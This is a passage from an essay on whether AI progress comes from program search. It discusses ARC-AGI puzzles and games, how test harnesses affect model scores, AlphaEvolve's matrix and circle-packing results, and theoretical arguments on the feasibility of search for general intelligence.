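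General language models without special preparation did badly on the original puzzles until they began to reason at length before answering. They now score close to the maximum on these puzzles. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that the best approaches combine learned representations, explicit composition of parts and efficient search.

High scores on the older versions of ARC are hard to interpret because a model can practise on millions of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation found a hint of this in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the puzzle files' codes for green (3) and magenta (6) although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colour codes. The foundation suspects that models have seen so many of these puzzles that they need to adapt very little. If so, part of the score reflects practice, which Chollet wanted to discount.

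A correct answer also doesn't show that the solver has found a reusable rule. A program that mirrors one row will mirror another, but a model may produce the right grid without a method it can use elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether models can apply a puzzle's rule to closely related tasks.

During Banburski and Alford's talk, a listener objected that any benchmark like ARC defines intelligence by a list of tasks, and there may always be another task that an observer would also consider a reasonable test. Banburski agreed that doing well on ARC wouldn't by itself amount to general intelligence.

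### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by acting.

The designers used an idea close to program search to keep the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions were 100 and 120 lines long, a joint solution of 110 lines or fewer would make the games too similar.

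They also checked that random play could not complete the levels after the first, even in a million steps. The score further penalises trial and error. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a system that completes a level gets

(human actions / system's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it earns 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it earns 1%.

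At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, although people could solve all the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on the foundation's analysis of 160 later attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did without working out how the game worked as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the container first. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as Breakout, with its bricks, paddle and ball.

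### What the software around a model contributes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on what the model sees, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember. A harness can contain much of the solution. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the credit for the first score belongs to the people who worked out how to play.

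A harness can also make a capable model look worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long game record. The model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

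Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that tests may use general settings available to every customer but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long records.

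ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with 62.7%, and Astra's score is still a large improvement on that.

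Astra also learned the games from little experience. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By the measure Chollet and his colleagues chose for the benchmark, it learns these games at least as efficiently as people do. The foundation still doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

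### Signs of program search in the games

Astra's notes contain compact, code-like descriptions of where objects are, how they interact and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to searching for a program that describes the environment, as Kaiser's agent does.

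But Astra's scores in the table did not depend on running such programs. Its notes show the model it settled on. Its reasoning between moves is hidden, so we can't tell whether it considers many models of a game and discards most of them, or arrives at a good one some other way.

The scoring can't settle this either, because it counts only actions in the game. A system that tests a million descriptions of the game internally before making a move gets the same score as one that guesses the right description at once. Low scores aren't decisive evidence against program search, because the 20% score in 2020 came from one small language and one way of searching it. Greenblatt did much better with a richer language and a better source of guesses.

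In a competition for open systems, ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a system that plays by writing and running Python, while the second- and third-placed systems choose their actions directly. This is a further hint that writing programs helps, but the winner also used a different language model, so the programs may not be why it won. The winner's developers found that it played worse with hand-made tools.

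### Programs that earn a score

For many problems, nobody can prove that a solution is the best possible, but it is easy to measure how good it is. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses such measurements to search for programs. A person supplies a starting program and a program that scores candidates. Language models suggest changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the models build on the successful ones.

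One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method for the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly takes 48^5 multiplications, about 255 million, compared with 49^5, about 282 million, for Strassen's.

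AlphaEvolve found its new matrix multiplication method indirectly, by modifying a program that searched numerically for such methods. The program's score depended on how few multiplications the resulting methods needed. Although a score guided the search, anyone can verify the new method exactly by multiplying out its formulas.

AlphaEvolve and similar systems do search through programs, and their results show that this can produce new mathematics. Another of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known total is about 2.64. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from Sakana AI, also improved on earlier arrangements after trying only about 150 programs. But these systems rely on people to define success. If the person writing the scorer forgot to make it check for overlaps, the best program would put 26 circles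 of radius 1/2 on top of each other, for a total of 13.

The scorer therefore has the same role as Kaiser's formula and can have the same faults, but it lacks the guarantee that a proof gives. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks current reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Building systems that give this feedback is expensive, which would limit how far program search can spread without human help.

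### Whether Turing machines matter to AI

Aaron Sloman argued in *The Irrelevance of Turing Machines to Artificial Intelligence* (2002) that AI owes little to Turing machines. In his account, computers descend both from machines that controlled physical processes, as automatic looms did, and from machines that operated on abstract things such as numbers. He argued that AI needs machines that combine these abilities, with many internal states that can change quickly and respond to the outside world. In his view, engineers could have developed such machines even if nobody had thought of a Turing machine.

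Kaiser can accept most of Sloman's argument, since any equally powerful model would serve his purpose and his practical system doesn't use Turing machines. But the argument counts against anyone who treats the Church-Turing thesis as evidence about how intelligence works.

Turing machines remain relevant to what AI systems cannot do. An engineer may never need to think about an unlimited tape, but the halting problem still implies that no software can tell for every program whether it is faulty.

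### Whether the search is too hard

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue more directly against the prospects of program search in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can collect as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with a response. She wants a learning method that turns these samples into a program of limited size. The program only has to respond as people do slightly more often than chance.

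They prove that no practical method can guarantee this, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers. A method is practical here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. The proof shows that a practical learning method with this guarantee could also distinguish data that a small program predicts perfectly from data that no small program predicts better than chance, which is already known to be hard in general.

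Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. In effect, it requires a learning method to work on any data that fit the formal description, while an engineer only needs one that works on data from people. If each response were an encrypted version of the situation, a small program containing the key could produce every response, but a learner would have to break the code. A method that works on all such data would have to break it too, although nobody thinks people's ordinary behaviour is encrypted this way.

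Guerzhoy thinks a better proof would have to define what makes behaviour human-like and take into account that particular learning systems favour some patterns over others. His reply seems right, since a result about all possible data implies little about one special kind.

Guerzhoy's reply shows only that this theorem doesn't rule out learning from people, not that such learning is feasible. Kaiser had already conceded that program search is intractable in general and hoped to make it work for particular classes of problem.

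### Whether training a network is program search

A trained neural network is a program in the sense that a Turing machine can carry out its calculations. The 2025 ARC competition winner used a model with four billion adjustable numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, there are 2^64,000,000,000 possible settings, and training picks one of them.

Training calculates how a small change to each number would affect the error on some examples, changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times, rather than going through these settings one by one. This is a search if the word covers any process that ends with one program out of many, but then every learning system searches for programs by definition, and no experiment could count against the claim.

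The claim is testable if it predicts which programs training will find. If it means that training tends to find short, general programs, then a network that has learned to add numbers of up to five digits should also add 20-digit numbers, as the six-row adding machine can. Banburski reported in 2021 that on such tests networks usually did well within the range of their training examples but badly beyond it. This is evidence against the claim for the networks of that time.

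Another test is to compare the order in which a system learns different tasks. A very short program can tell whether a string of 40 random zeros and ones has an even number of ones, so a search in order of program length should find it early. But a program that looks at only 39 of the digits is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, so small improvements offer little guidance towards the full rule. No short program can reproduce a list of a thousand names with random telephone numbers, yet a network can learn the list one entry at a time. If networks reliably learn the list first, a search for short programs is a poor description of their training.

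These tests should distinguish training from what a trained model does while solving a problem. Greenblatt's system searched through programs, whether or not GPT-4o's training did.

### Whether a program searcher would be enough

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gives perhaps the best reason to think that a search could produce general intelligence, which is that evolution produced the human mind despite being, as he describes it, a remarkably unintelligent algorithm. He proposes building algorithms that would generate AI in a similar way, by improving the design of networks and how they learn, and by creating environments for the networks to learn in.

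Evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, as Clune acknowledges, so its success doesn't show that people would have enough computation to repeat it. He also considers creating suitable environments the hardest part of his proposal. A program searcher alone would not create them, because Kaiser's procedure works only on the problems it is given, apart from the problem of improving itself.

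The searcher also needs some way to recognise success. ARC-AGI-3 makes success harder to recognise by not telling players the goal. But according to OpenAI, the model has access to its current level number, so reaching the next level indicates that it has done something right. Someone who starts an unfamiliar job, or wonders what to do with her life, has no equivalent of the level number.

Searching for a program that chooses good goals runs into the same difficulty, because the searcher would need a formula or a scorer for good goals. Evolution had no such formula, but organisms that survived and reproduced passed on their genes, which served as a scorer without anyone having to write one.
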